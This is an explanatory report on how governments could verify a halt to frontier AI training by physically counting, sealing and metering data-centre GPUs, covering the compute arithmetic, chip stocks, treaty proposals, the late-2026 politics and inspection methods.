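# Verifying a halt to frontier AI training by physically inspecting data-centre GPUs: cost, feasibility and timeline

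## What a verified halt would require

A verified halt to frontier AI training is an agreement between governments to stop training the most capable AI models, on terms that let each government check that the others have stopped. No such agreement exists. The reason to think one could work is that frontier training needs tens of thousands of specialised processors running together for weeks or months, and the largest data centres that hold them draw as much electricity as a city. Processors are harder to hide than software, which anyone can copy for free and send across a border unseen. Inspectors can visit the processors, count them and check whether they are running. Most researchers who design such agreements therefore start with the hardware.

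### Chips, training runs and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that does the bulk arithmetic of AI models. The usual standard for comparison is Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that draws 700 watts. It costs about $25,000, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips. Operators mount the chips in servers, stack the servers in cabinets called racks, and connect the racks with fast cables so that thousands of chips can work on one calculation. A data centre is the building that houses the racks, with its power supply and cooling.

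The same chips do both training and inference. Training creates or improves a model by processing an enormous amount of data and gradually adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running the finished model for its users. Both consist of long sequences of multiplications and additions, and they look alike to an inspector standing between the racks.

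Researchers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it takes:

training FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training. No real run keeps every chip fully busy, and 40% of the peak is a reasonable assumption. For 100,000 H100s over 90 days, the sum is:

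100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations, so the same chips would need just under five months to match it.

Counting chips is useful because, by the formula, a state that cheats with a tenth of the chips needs ten times as long to do the same amount of computation. The formula does not show how good the resulting model will be, because better algorithms get more out of each operation every year. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares a limit on computing power to a limit on a car's fuel, which holds only until engineers build a more efficient engine.

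### What inspectors would have to establish

The inspecting party would have to verify that the declared chips are where the host (the state or company whose site it is) says they are, that those chips are off, and that no significant number exists anywhere else. All three conditions have to hold at once, because the host could otherwise keep training by hiding a fifth of its chips in an unlisted warehouse or by running the declared chips at night.

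The threshold for "significant" depends on the size of training run that the agreement forbids. The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's researchers think that AI developers are not on course to make superhuman AI safe before they build it, and that human extinction could follow. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025), or other chips of the same total capacity, outside a monitored site. An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), considers larger groups of perhaps 5,000 chips. Several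 such groups in different places could carry out one large run together.

The formula gives the time that hidden chips would need, again at 40% of peak:

| Hidden chips (H100s or equivalent) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | about 2,500 years |
| 5,000 | 6 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 5 months |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 2 weeks |

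The 16-chip limit has a practical basis, since the smallest forbidden training run would take five years on that many chips. The FLOP ceiling is low by today's standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much compute. If a halt aimed only at runs the size of Grok 4's, the inspecting party could tolerate a few thousand missing chips, and the danger would begin somewhere in the tens of thousands. The tolerable number would fall as algorithms improved.

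### How many chips there are, and where

Analysts add up chips of different makes by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. In Epoch AI's data, an older Nvidia A100 counts for about a third of an H100, and the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, for about a seventh. Newer chips count for more than one H100. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* page rates them at 2 million H100-equivalents. Inspectors would have to find and tag each physical chip, so they would need the number of chips rather than the H100-equivalents reported in headlines.

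Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. In May, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) put it at around 20 million. Epoch AI's ownership data, which run to the end of 2025, imply the same total, since they give Google 5 million, or a quarter of the world's stock. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Growth at that pace would take the 20 million to something like 50 million at the end of 2026. This projection could easily be off by ten million either way, but the stock is clearly growing. At that pace, a treaty that took a year to negotiate would cover more than twice the hardware that existed when the talks began. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the chips already draw tens of gigawatts, about as much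 as New York state.

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China, with the remaining 18% or so elsewhere. The gap between the two countries is wider by ownership. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share held by Chinese companies at just over 5%.

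The Chinese figures are the least reliable. The ownership estimate excludes capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad and smuggled chips, which the researchers Grunewald and Fist put at over 100,000 for 2024 alone. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese entries in Epoch AI's data on computing clusters as lower bounds. Even an error of 2% of the world total would amount to a million H100-equivalents. With that many, a laboratory could run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

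The number of sites is harder to give than the number of chips. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* reports that Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters held 786 entries for 2010 to 2025, 482 of them with a confirmed location and performance figure. A cluster is not quite the same as a site, and some of the older ones have surely closed. More seriously, the database covers only 10 to 20% of the world's cluster performance, according to Epoch AI's documentation, as cited in Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI*.

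Fifty million H100-equivalents could fill at most 500 sites of 100,000 each, or 10,000 sites of 5,000 each. The number of sites with at least 100,000 must be well under 500, because the biggest hold far more than that. In mid-2026 the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle held about 700,000 H100-equivalents, drew 1.1 gigawatts and had cost $35 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since overtaken it. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. A few hundred visits would therefore cover a large part of the world's AI computing power, but a strict agreement would also have to cover the many small sites those visits would miss.

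### Full shutdown or training-only halt

A full shutdown switches off every chip the agreement covers. A training-only halt forbids new frontier models but lets inference continue. Rodriguez describes a training-only halt when she writes that the companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and the public could go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini exactly as before. The MIRI draft also aims, in the long run, to preserve access to current AI applications that its drafters consider safe.

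A training-only halt is much more attractive as policy than a full shutdown, but it is also much harder to verify. An inspector with simple instruments can confirm that a chip is off, because it draws no current and gives off no heat, but can learn almost nothing about what a running chip is computing by standing next to it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that outside measurements such as power consumption would reliably distinguish training from other work if the host were a well-funded state with a reason to disguise it. They see more promise in methods that check the computation itself. The host could keep a register of everything its chips do, and the inspecting party could re-run samples of that work on computers that both sides trust. Those computers would first have to be built, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

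### Proposals since 2024

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) drew up a first catalogue of ten methods for detecting unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs. Five need no permission from the suspected state: satellite and infrared images, whistleblowers, electricity data, customs records and financial intelligence. Three are inspections, which need access to data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The other two, location tracking and automatic reporting of forbidden use, depend on new features in the chips. They also described a way to defeat each method, such as putting a data centre underground or inside a power station, and hoped that combining methods would let one cover the gaps of another.

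Scher and Thiergart judged in November 2024 that inspectors could begin at once to visit data centres, count chips and install cameras, whereas most other methods would first need years of research. They also advised governments to track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding secret buildings, because the supply chain is narrow and many small buildings can together do the work of one large one.

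In 2025 researchers described the technical options for verification in more detail: security features on the chip itself, network taps that copy the data passing between chips, sensors that record power use, and human sources such as interviews with staff. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford, argues that governments' ability to agree on a rule may depend on whether they can verify it, so money spent on verification now widens the range of agreements open to them later.

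The MIRI draft, which followed in November 2025, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor how chips are used. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at the start. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because these would allow developers to train more capable models without exceeding a limit on FLOP. It acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

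These writers agree closely, but their works are not independent, because Aaron Scher is an author of three of the four and Peter Barnett of two. Engineers have only begun to test the ideas. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the hardware mechanisms in policy proposals remain "largely unexamined from an engineering perspective". Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes the first workshop on verifying AI treaties, which drew about 40 people. A broader meeting in May 2026 on how outsiders can gather trustworthy evidence about AI systems drew more than 100, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from June, describes monitoring equipment that operators could fit quickly to existing data centres. Its intended uses include slowdown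 agreements between rival states.

### Politics at the end of 2026

In September 2026, heads of AI companies joined the calls to slow down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he asked for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination among companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. Later that month President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and external auditors, which the Associated Press reported as an agreement to "self-police". The accord does not provide for a halt or for foreign inspectors. Rodriguez explains that such promises tend to stay weak because each week that one company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and take its customers, investors and researchers.

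At their September summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Ahead of the two presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and let each side alert the other to serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). He listed nothing that would let one side enter the other's data centres.

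The Shenzhen talks produced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays the Chinese news agency's account, in which Xi also spoke of ensuring that AI "remains under human control". Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

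According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Trump told reporters that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A shutdown of the world's data centres would conflict with that condition. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and VOA quotes her saying that this cannot wait until 2027. The administration does not share her position, and nothing on the public record suggests that the US or Chinese government is negotiating a halt.

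### Why a treaty signed today would mean switching off

Negotiations over a halt could begin suddenly, for instance after a serious accident, and negotiators would then have to work with whatever verification methods existed. Inspectors can establish where a chip is and whether it is running, but not yet what it is computing, at least not if the host is determined to mislead them. Wasil and colleagues say in a note to one of their charts that for an inspection to reveal a forbidden training run, the chips would probably have to keep logs of their activity, which would require new rules for hardware.

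A government that distrusts the other side then has two poor options. It can take the host's word that the running chips are only serving customers, or insist that they stop. Scher and colleagues choose the second as a fallback, with a clause that requires chips to be shut down where nobody can verify their use.

The conclusion depends on how much doubt the parties will tolerate. A state that feared only very large violations might accept weaker evidence, such as staff interviews, whistleblowers and rough monitoring of power use and data traffic, and allow inference to continue. Scher and Thiergart think that many AI agreements could be verified even at short notice, given enough political will. They also think that operators could soon limit the data flowing in and out of small groups of chips, with only minor changes to existing technology, so that the chips could answer users but not join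 a large training run. If they are right, the dark period might be short. But their design exists only on paper, and a government that had to decide this year whether a rival had stopped training would have little evidence to rely on except chips that are visibly off.

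## Confirming that chips are where they were declared

A hall of powered-off racks proves little unless the racks hold all the chips the host declared. If the host had filled some of its servers with broken cards, the hall would look much the same. Inspectors therefore have to establish the chip count before they check that the chips are off. That takes one slow visit to each declared site (a data centre that the host has listed and opened to inspection), then some way to keep the count accurate after the inspectors leave.

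### The first inspection

The host starts with a declaration. Under the low-tech scheme that Scher and Thiergart outline, each country reports where its AI data centres are and how many chips they hold, and operators update a central registry whenever chips change hands or move. The registry might also cover data centres that hold no AI chips but could take them, perhaps every one that draws more than a megawatt, which is enough for about 1,000 H100s. For a halt, the declaration should also include a floor plan of the building and each chip's serial number, server and rack, so that even one chip in the wrong slot would contradict it.

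Inspectors next compare the building with the plan. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, calls this step design information verification. The operator supplies drawings of the plant, and inspectors walk through it to check them, returning when the operator alters the building. In a data centre they would measure the halls from inside and outside to find space missing from the plan, and follow the power cables and cooling pipes to where they end. A hidden room with 5,000 H100s needs at least 3.5 megawatts for the chips alone, and a supply line of that size is hard to hide from inspectors who are allowed to lift the floor panels. A search of a big site could easily miss a cupboard with 16 chips, which needs about 11 kilowatts, no more than a large home charger for an electric car.

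Hosts will dislike the inspectors' walk through the data centre because it also shows a rival the building's layout, suppliers and security. Scher and Thiergart regard the access inspectors need as the main drawback of physical inspection.

Nvidia's recent racks hold 72 chips each, so 100,000 chips fill about 1,400 racks, which two people could count in a morning. The older H100 servers hold eight chips each, so the same number of chips fills 12,500 servers. But a count establishes only that the boxes are there, and an empty case with a working status light would pass, so inspectors have to open some. On the day, they pick servers at random from the declared list, the host's technicians slide each one out and remove the lid, and an inspector reads the serial numbers. The choice has to be random and made that day, because a host that knew in advance which servers would be opened could take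 chips from all the others.

A state could copy a chip's serial number, but many recent AI chips also carry a secret cryptographic key that is unique to the chip. In a check called attestation, the inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip returns it signed with the key, and the inspector compares the signature with the manufacturer's records. If someone extracts the key, any other device holding it could pass for the chip. Scher and Thiergart think that existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable states, because the chips do not appear to have been tested very rigorously. Another weakness is that China would have to trust Nvidia's records and the United States would have to trust Huawei's.

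A physical fingerprint would avoid the need for a key. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test that recognises an individual chip from its silicon, and a separate probe that checks whether the chip belongs to the class its owner claims. The work concerns rented cloud GPUs, and nobody has shown that it would work against a state that makes its own chips. Inspectors could still take such fingerprints at the first visit and compare them at later ones. Proving that a chip contains no hidden functions is far harder, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the comparison of a scanned chip with its published design among the research still to be done. This hardly matters for a count, because the inspector needs to know only that the object in the server is a working AI chip of the declared type. Timing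 it on a known calculation would expose most fakes.

All these electronic tests require the chip to be powered on. A treaty that orders a full shutdown should schedule the tests before the chips are switched off, or let inspectors switch on the sampled servers one at a time.

### How many chips to check

The size of the sample depends on how many missing chips the treaty can tolerate. A standard approximation from statistics gives it:

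n ≈ (1 − β^(1/d)) × (N − (d − 1)/2)

Here N is the number of declared chips, d is the number missing or fake, β is the accepted chance of overlooking them all, and n is the number to check. If inspectors check n chips out of N, the sample omits any particular missing or fake chip with a probability of roughly 1 − n/N, and omits all d of them with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting the second probability equal to β and solving for n gives the formula, apart from the small term (d − 1)/2, which accounts for inspectors never checking the same chip twice.

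For a site with 100,000 declared chips and a 5% accepted chance of failure, the formula gives these samples:

| Chips missing | Chips to check | Share of the site |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 298 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 2,950 | 3% |
| 16 | about 17,100 | 17% |

Large thefts take few checks to detect. If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips are missing, about 300 random checks will probably reveal it, and the same number would do if 1% of ten million chips were missing. Small thefts take far more checks, because to have a good chance of noticing that 16 chips are gone, inspectors must check about 17% of the stock, however large it is. That means 17,100 chips at this site, or 1.7 million in a stock of ten million. Because the chips are picked at random, the 17,100 would be spread across about 9,700 of the site's 12,500 eight-chip servers. Inspectors would have to open about three in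 four servers, so it would make sense to open them all.

Sampling therefore cannot enforce a limit as low as the 16 chips in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. One option is a full census, in which inspectors identify every chip once, at the factory or on the first visit, and then rely on seals and cameras. The other is to keep 16 as the legal limit but design the inspections to catch larger quantities. How much larger depends on the size of training run the treaty is meant to prevent. At 40% of peak throughput, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, which is too fast for inspectors who visit once a quarter. A hundred would take more than nine months. For a ceiling that strict, sampling about 3,000 chips at each large site two or three times a year seems a sensible minimum. If the treaty were meant to prevent only runs the size of Grok 4's, a sample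 of 300 could be enough.

A host could try to stay below the threshold everywhere by taking a few chips from each site, but the chance that inspectors detect a removal grows with the number of sites. Suppose the host removes 16 chips from each of 100 sites and inspectors check 300 chips at each. They have a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong at a given site, but the chance that they find nothing wrong at any of the 100 sites is under 1%.

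The formula also assumes that every check is correct and that a mismatch means a missing chip, but real inventories contain errors. If one record in a thousand is wrong because a technician swapped a server and forgot to log it, a sample of 17,100 will include about 17 innocent mismatches. The treaty would need a rule for these, such as giving the host a day to produce the chip and requiring a larger sample if it cannot.

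### Keeping the count valid

A count describes one day. The host could remove chips the next morning, so the inspecting party has to make removal visible.

A tamper-evident seal is a closure that nobody can open and restore without leaving a trace. It does not have to be strong. One common design is a loop of plastic optical fibres, passed through the door handles of a rack and clamped at the ends. The clamp cuts some of the fibres at random, so light shone through the loop produces a pattern unique to that seal. The inspector photographs the pattern and compares it with a second photograph taken at the next visit. Under a full shutdown, seals on rack doors can stay closed for months, and one inspector can check a whole row in minutes. Seals are much less practical in a working data centre, because technicians need to open the racks.

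Cameras cover the period between visits. Data centres already have them, but a host could doctor the footage, and Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to install their own. The cameras should point at the chips, to show whether anyone removes, adds or alters them, and away from screens and documents. Each camera needs a sealed case, a battery and a key to sign its pictures, so that the host cannot substitute an old recording. If a camera fails, an intact seal is good evidence that nothing happened while it was down, and if a seal breaks, footage can show whether it was an accident.

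Portal monitoring means a permanent watch on the entrances. The host closes all but one or two loading doors, the inspectors seal the rest, and everything big enough to contain a chip passes them on its way in or out. Scher and Thiergart think the fences and cameras that data centres already have would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them. Arms-control treaties have used portal monitoring at missile factories. Chips are much smaller than missiles, and a single one on its circuit board fits in a rucksack, so the watch also has to cover the staff entrance, with bag searches or an X-ray machine.

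Repairs are the routine reason for chips to leave a site. They would nearly stop in a full shutdown, because chips that are off rarely fail and nobody needs to replace those that do, but they would be constant in a training-only halt. If 5% of running chips failed in a year, a site with 100,000 would remove about 14 a day and exceed the draft treaty's 16-chip limit in little more than a day. Without checks, the easiest way to remove a working chip would be to declare it faulty. Each swap would therefore need a record of the chips removed and installed, made in front of a camera or an inspector. The faulty chip could wait in a sealed cage until inspectors confirmed that it no longer worked and watched the host crush it, or until it left for a registered repair shop.

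Scher and Thiergart rated these measures in November 2024:

| Measure | Feasibility | Time to design and put in place |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | High | under 1 year |
| Counting and identifying chips on site | High | under 1 year |
| Joint watch on perimeter and portals | High | under 2 years |
| Chip identity that resists forgery | High | 1–3 years |
| Tamper-evident seals, packaging and video for chips | High | 1–5 years |
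| Remote location by signal delay | High | 2–4 years |
| Remote location by GPS | Medium | 2–4 years |

"High" means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle. The times assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but worldwide, and they have low confidence in most of the estimates. The order of the list is more believable than the numbers, because counting chips takes people and an inventory, while any method that relies on the chip's own electronics must be tested against opponents who can take the chip apart. The range for seals is wide because some kinds would go only on new chips, while ordinary seals on rack doors should be available much sooner than five years.

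### Moving chips into fewer sites

Much of this work has to be done for each building, however few chips it holds. Each building needs a search against its floor plan, cameras, a guarded entrance and someone to respond when a seal breaks. Spreading a million chips across 200 buildings instead of ten multiplies this work by twenty, even though the random sample stays the same size. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest moving AI chips into a small number of sites. The chips' owners would keep ownership, and customers could still use the chips over the internet, as with any cloud service. Scher and Thiergart add that if fewer countries hold large numbers of chips, fewer governments have to take part for an agreement to work. Scher and colleagues also include consolidation in the chip controls in their draft.

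The largest data centres would stay as they are, and only the many small ones would move their chips. Inspectors would read the serial numbers at the old site and seal the crates once the host's technicians had packed them. At the new site, a second team would check the seals and the numbers against the same list. If 200 sites held 5,000 H100s each, the million chips would fill 125,000 eight-chip servers of about 130 kilograms each. At 100 servers to a lorry, that is 1,250 loads, a large but ordinary job for a freight company. The newer 72-chip racks are harder to move because they weigh well over a tonne and technicians must first drain their liquid cooling.

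Relocated chips need only a dry, guarded warehouse under a full shutdown, but under a training-only halt they have to keep running. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need 130 megawatts, so a million would need 1.3 gigawatts. That is more than the whole New Carlisle site drew in mid-2026, and spare capacity of this size hardly exists. Under a training-only halt, most small sites would probably have to stay in place for years or shut down.

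Consolidation also creates a security risk, because moving chips from 200 buildings to a few sites would let a government that decided to break the treaty seize them all quickly. A data centre with a million working chips would be more dangerous than an unpowered warehouse, because the government could more easily train a model there. The parties could reduce the risk by choosing warehouses far from any large power supply, or in a third country.

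### Checking location from a distance

Inspectors might not have to travel if chips could report where they are. The method with most support estimates a chip's distance from how long it takes to reply to a signal. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and times how long the chip takes to sign it with its key and send it back. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. A chip that replies in three milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Each landmark server's timing places the chip within a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. A host can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive faster than light allows. GPS signals are much easier to fake, so *Location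 Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), favours timing even though it is far less precise. The study's cost estimate, as quoted by Ansari, is under $1 million over several years for several dozen landmark servers.

Signals take longer to cross real networks than they would in a straight fibre, which limits how accurately timing can locate a chip. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports a trial in which the timings accepted the true location and ruled out 9 of 11 false ones around the world, but not the other two. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes timing chips over the mobile network, explains that the verifier must allow for the slowest honest reply, and that each millisecond of allowance lets a cheat relay the signal over about 100 kilometres of fibre. Honest reply times vary on mobile networks, so a chip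 that erased its key after one late reply would soon disable itself even if nobody had cheated. The paper therefore proposes giving each chip short-lived permission to run, so that a late reply only suspends it until it passes the next test.

The best publicly reported accuracy for locating chips is about 20 miles (32 kilometres). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) attributes the figure to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), citing an article in Tech Times. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell a declared data centre from a warehouse across town. A host that wanted to hide chips from treaty inspectors would not need to send them abroad.

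CSET's assessment is more favourable because it deals with smuggling. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise. Feldgoise's team compared physical inspections, inspections by post and by video, inventory software, and geolocation on whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and signal timing met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspection did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any of them. The team still recommends physical inspection as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious cases.

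That result does not apply to verifying a halt. An export regulator wants leads on chips that have gone to the wrong country, and each one it finds is useful. A treaty partner needs assurance about nearly all the chips in a country whose government may itself be cheating and has laboratories that can extract the chips' keys. In such a country, physical inspection lets someone see the chips, which timing measurements cannot do.

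The United States is nevertheless building remote checks first. Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it is an open-source program that runs on the customer's servers and sends operating data to an Nvidia cloud service. It works on chips of the H100's generation and the next two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but only the later two support cryptographic attestation.

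On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that rent out AI chips, to use its tracking software. It also signalled openness to government limits on exports of such chips to American adversaries. Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard as *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, called this a notable shift for a company that had long resisted tighter export controls. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, probably around 1% of the world's AI chips or less. The announcement gives no start date, and Voltgrid News points out that no outside party has checked the number. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers after delivery to see whether the chips are still there, so it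 will not rely on the software alone.

Congress may make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the House in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to none, according to the timeline in The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. The Senate has included the bill in its version of the annual defence act, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November. It had not become law by the start of December, when negotiators were still working on the final text.

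The bill does not require remote tracking. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" among the mechanisms the department may choose. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that periodic visits give a cheat time to move things, and that inspections have to be random or at very short notice. The same objection would apply to the identity sample in a treaty inspection.

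In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's remote tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had assured him privately, though never in writing, that the company could do it (interview relayed in Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia's requirement of 30 November suggests that Foster was right about ordinary commercial use, but it doesn't show whether the method would withstand an attack by a state.

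Remote checks cannot confirm where chips are during a full shutdown, because a chip that is off cannot reply to a signal. The landmark server cannot distinguish a chip sitting unplugged in its rack from one running in a hidden building with its connection cut. The inspecting party then has to rely on its seals, its cameras and its staff at the entrances. Remote checks could help before a shutdown, by showing roughly where the chips are while inspectors prepare their visits. They could also help in a training-only halt, where inspectors would have reason to visit a site if a chip there stopped replying.

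## Confirming that chips are switched off

Once inspectors know how many chips a site holds, they have to confirm that none are running and that none will start while nobody is watching. "Off" can mean several things, which makes this harder. For example, a server that has only been shut down can be restarted remotely.

### Degrees of "off"

A halt agreement would have to name one of the following states, or a sequence of them:

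| State | What an inspector checks | What the host does to reverse it | Time to restart 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Meter readings only, since fans and lights stay on | Starts a program | Minutes |
| Powered down | Racks are silent and cold | Sends a start command | Hours |
| Breaker locked and sealed | Breaker is open, seal is intact, no voltage reaches the rack | Cuts the locks, switches the rows on, restarts the cooling | About a day |
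| Cables removed | Sockets are empty, cables are in a sealed store | Refits and tests the cables | A day or two for power leads, about two weeks for network cables |
| Chips taken out and stored | Racks are empty, sealed crates match the inventory | Returns, reinstalls, connects and tests the servers | A month or more |

The restart times are rough estimates, based on the manual work involved rather than on any trial.

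Requiring chips only to be idle is too weak a standard. Idle servers still draw perhaps a fifth of their full power, so a 100-megawatt site would draw around 20 megawatts when idle, and normal fluctuations in that load could hide a few thousand busy chips. Powering the servers down is better, but each contains a small controller that stays on while the server is plugged in, so that operators can start the server remotely. At 40 watts each, the controllers in 12,500 eight-chip servers would draw half a megawatt, about as much as 400 or 500 working H100s.

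Opening the circuit breaker, the switch that connects a row of racks to its supply, removes this background. The inspector then checks that the cables on the rack side are dead, padlocks the breaker's handle and seals it. Electricians already padlock breakers before they work on factory machinery, so the equipment is cheap and familiar. Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of where verification methods stop working, that an operator can cut power to all the chips in a building from a single point. Sealing one main breaker is quick, but the host would need to cut only one lock to restore power. Locking each row as well would slow a restart and show inspectors which rows the host had switched on.

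Removing parts makes the halt more visible and harder to undo. AI chips need racks, cooling and network equipment to work, so Scher and Thiergart see many ways to show that they are out of use. The simplest is to stack them on a table. Sealing the breakers seems the sensible standard for the first weeks, because inspectors could do it quickly at every large site. The parties could then decide whether a slower restart was worth the labour of taking the machines apart.

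### Electricity, heat and network traffic

Electricity reaches a chip through a substation, transformers, switchboards, batteries that bridge power cuts, and the cables to its rack. One meter at the substation covers the whole site, and the electricity company's records provide a second reading. A sensor clamped around the cable to a row of racks covers much less, but it detects power from any source and should read zero during a full shutdown.

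Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1 megawatt per 1,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart give 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 megawatts per 1,000. The chips alone use 0.7 megawatts per 1,000, and most of the rest goes to other server parts and cooling. A rack of four eight-chip servers would therefore draw roughly 30 to 40 kilowatts, which any meter on its cable would register.

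A meter at the substation can also reveal 1,000 running chips if the rest of the site draws little power. A halted 100-megawatt site still needs lighting, fire detection, guards' offices and some protection against frost and damp, and its transformers lose a little power whenever they are live. If this comes to 1.5 megawatts, switching on 1,000 chips would raise the total to at least 2.5 megawatts, a clear jump in the hourly record. Sixteen chips would add about 20 kilowatts, no more than a large air-conditioning unit, and only a meter near the rack would reveal them. The substation's current sensors, if sized for 100 megawatts, also lose accuracy near the bottom of their range, so inspectors should add one sized for the halted load.

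The host could hide running chips by inflating the site's background power use. It might declare a megawatt of electric heaters for frost protection, run them from the first day, and later replace them with chips that draw as much power and give off as much heat. The agreement should therefore list every remaining load and set a maximum, so that inspectors can switch off each item in turn and check that the meter falls by the expected amount.

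Heat provides a second measurement that doesn't depend on the electricity meter. For water cooling the calculation is:

heat removed (kilowatts) = flow (litres per second) × 4.2 × temperature rise (°C)

A host that bypassed the electricity meter would still have to remove the chips' heat from the building. Removing 1 megawatt takes about 24 litres of water a second if the water warms by 10°C. In a halted hall, the pumps on the chips' cooling circuit should be stopped and the pipes in and out equally warm. An inspector can check this with two thermometers and a flow sensor strapped to the outside of the pipes. Scher and Thiergart suggest thermal imaging as a possible check from outside the building, though it could easily miss a small load in a big building.

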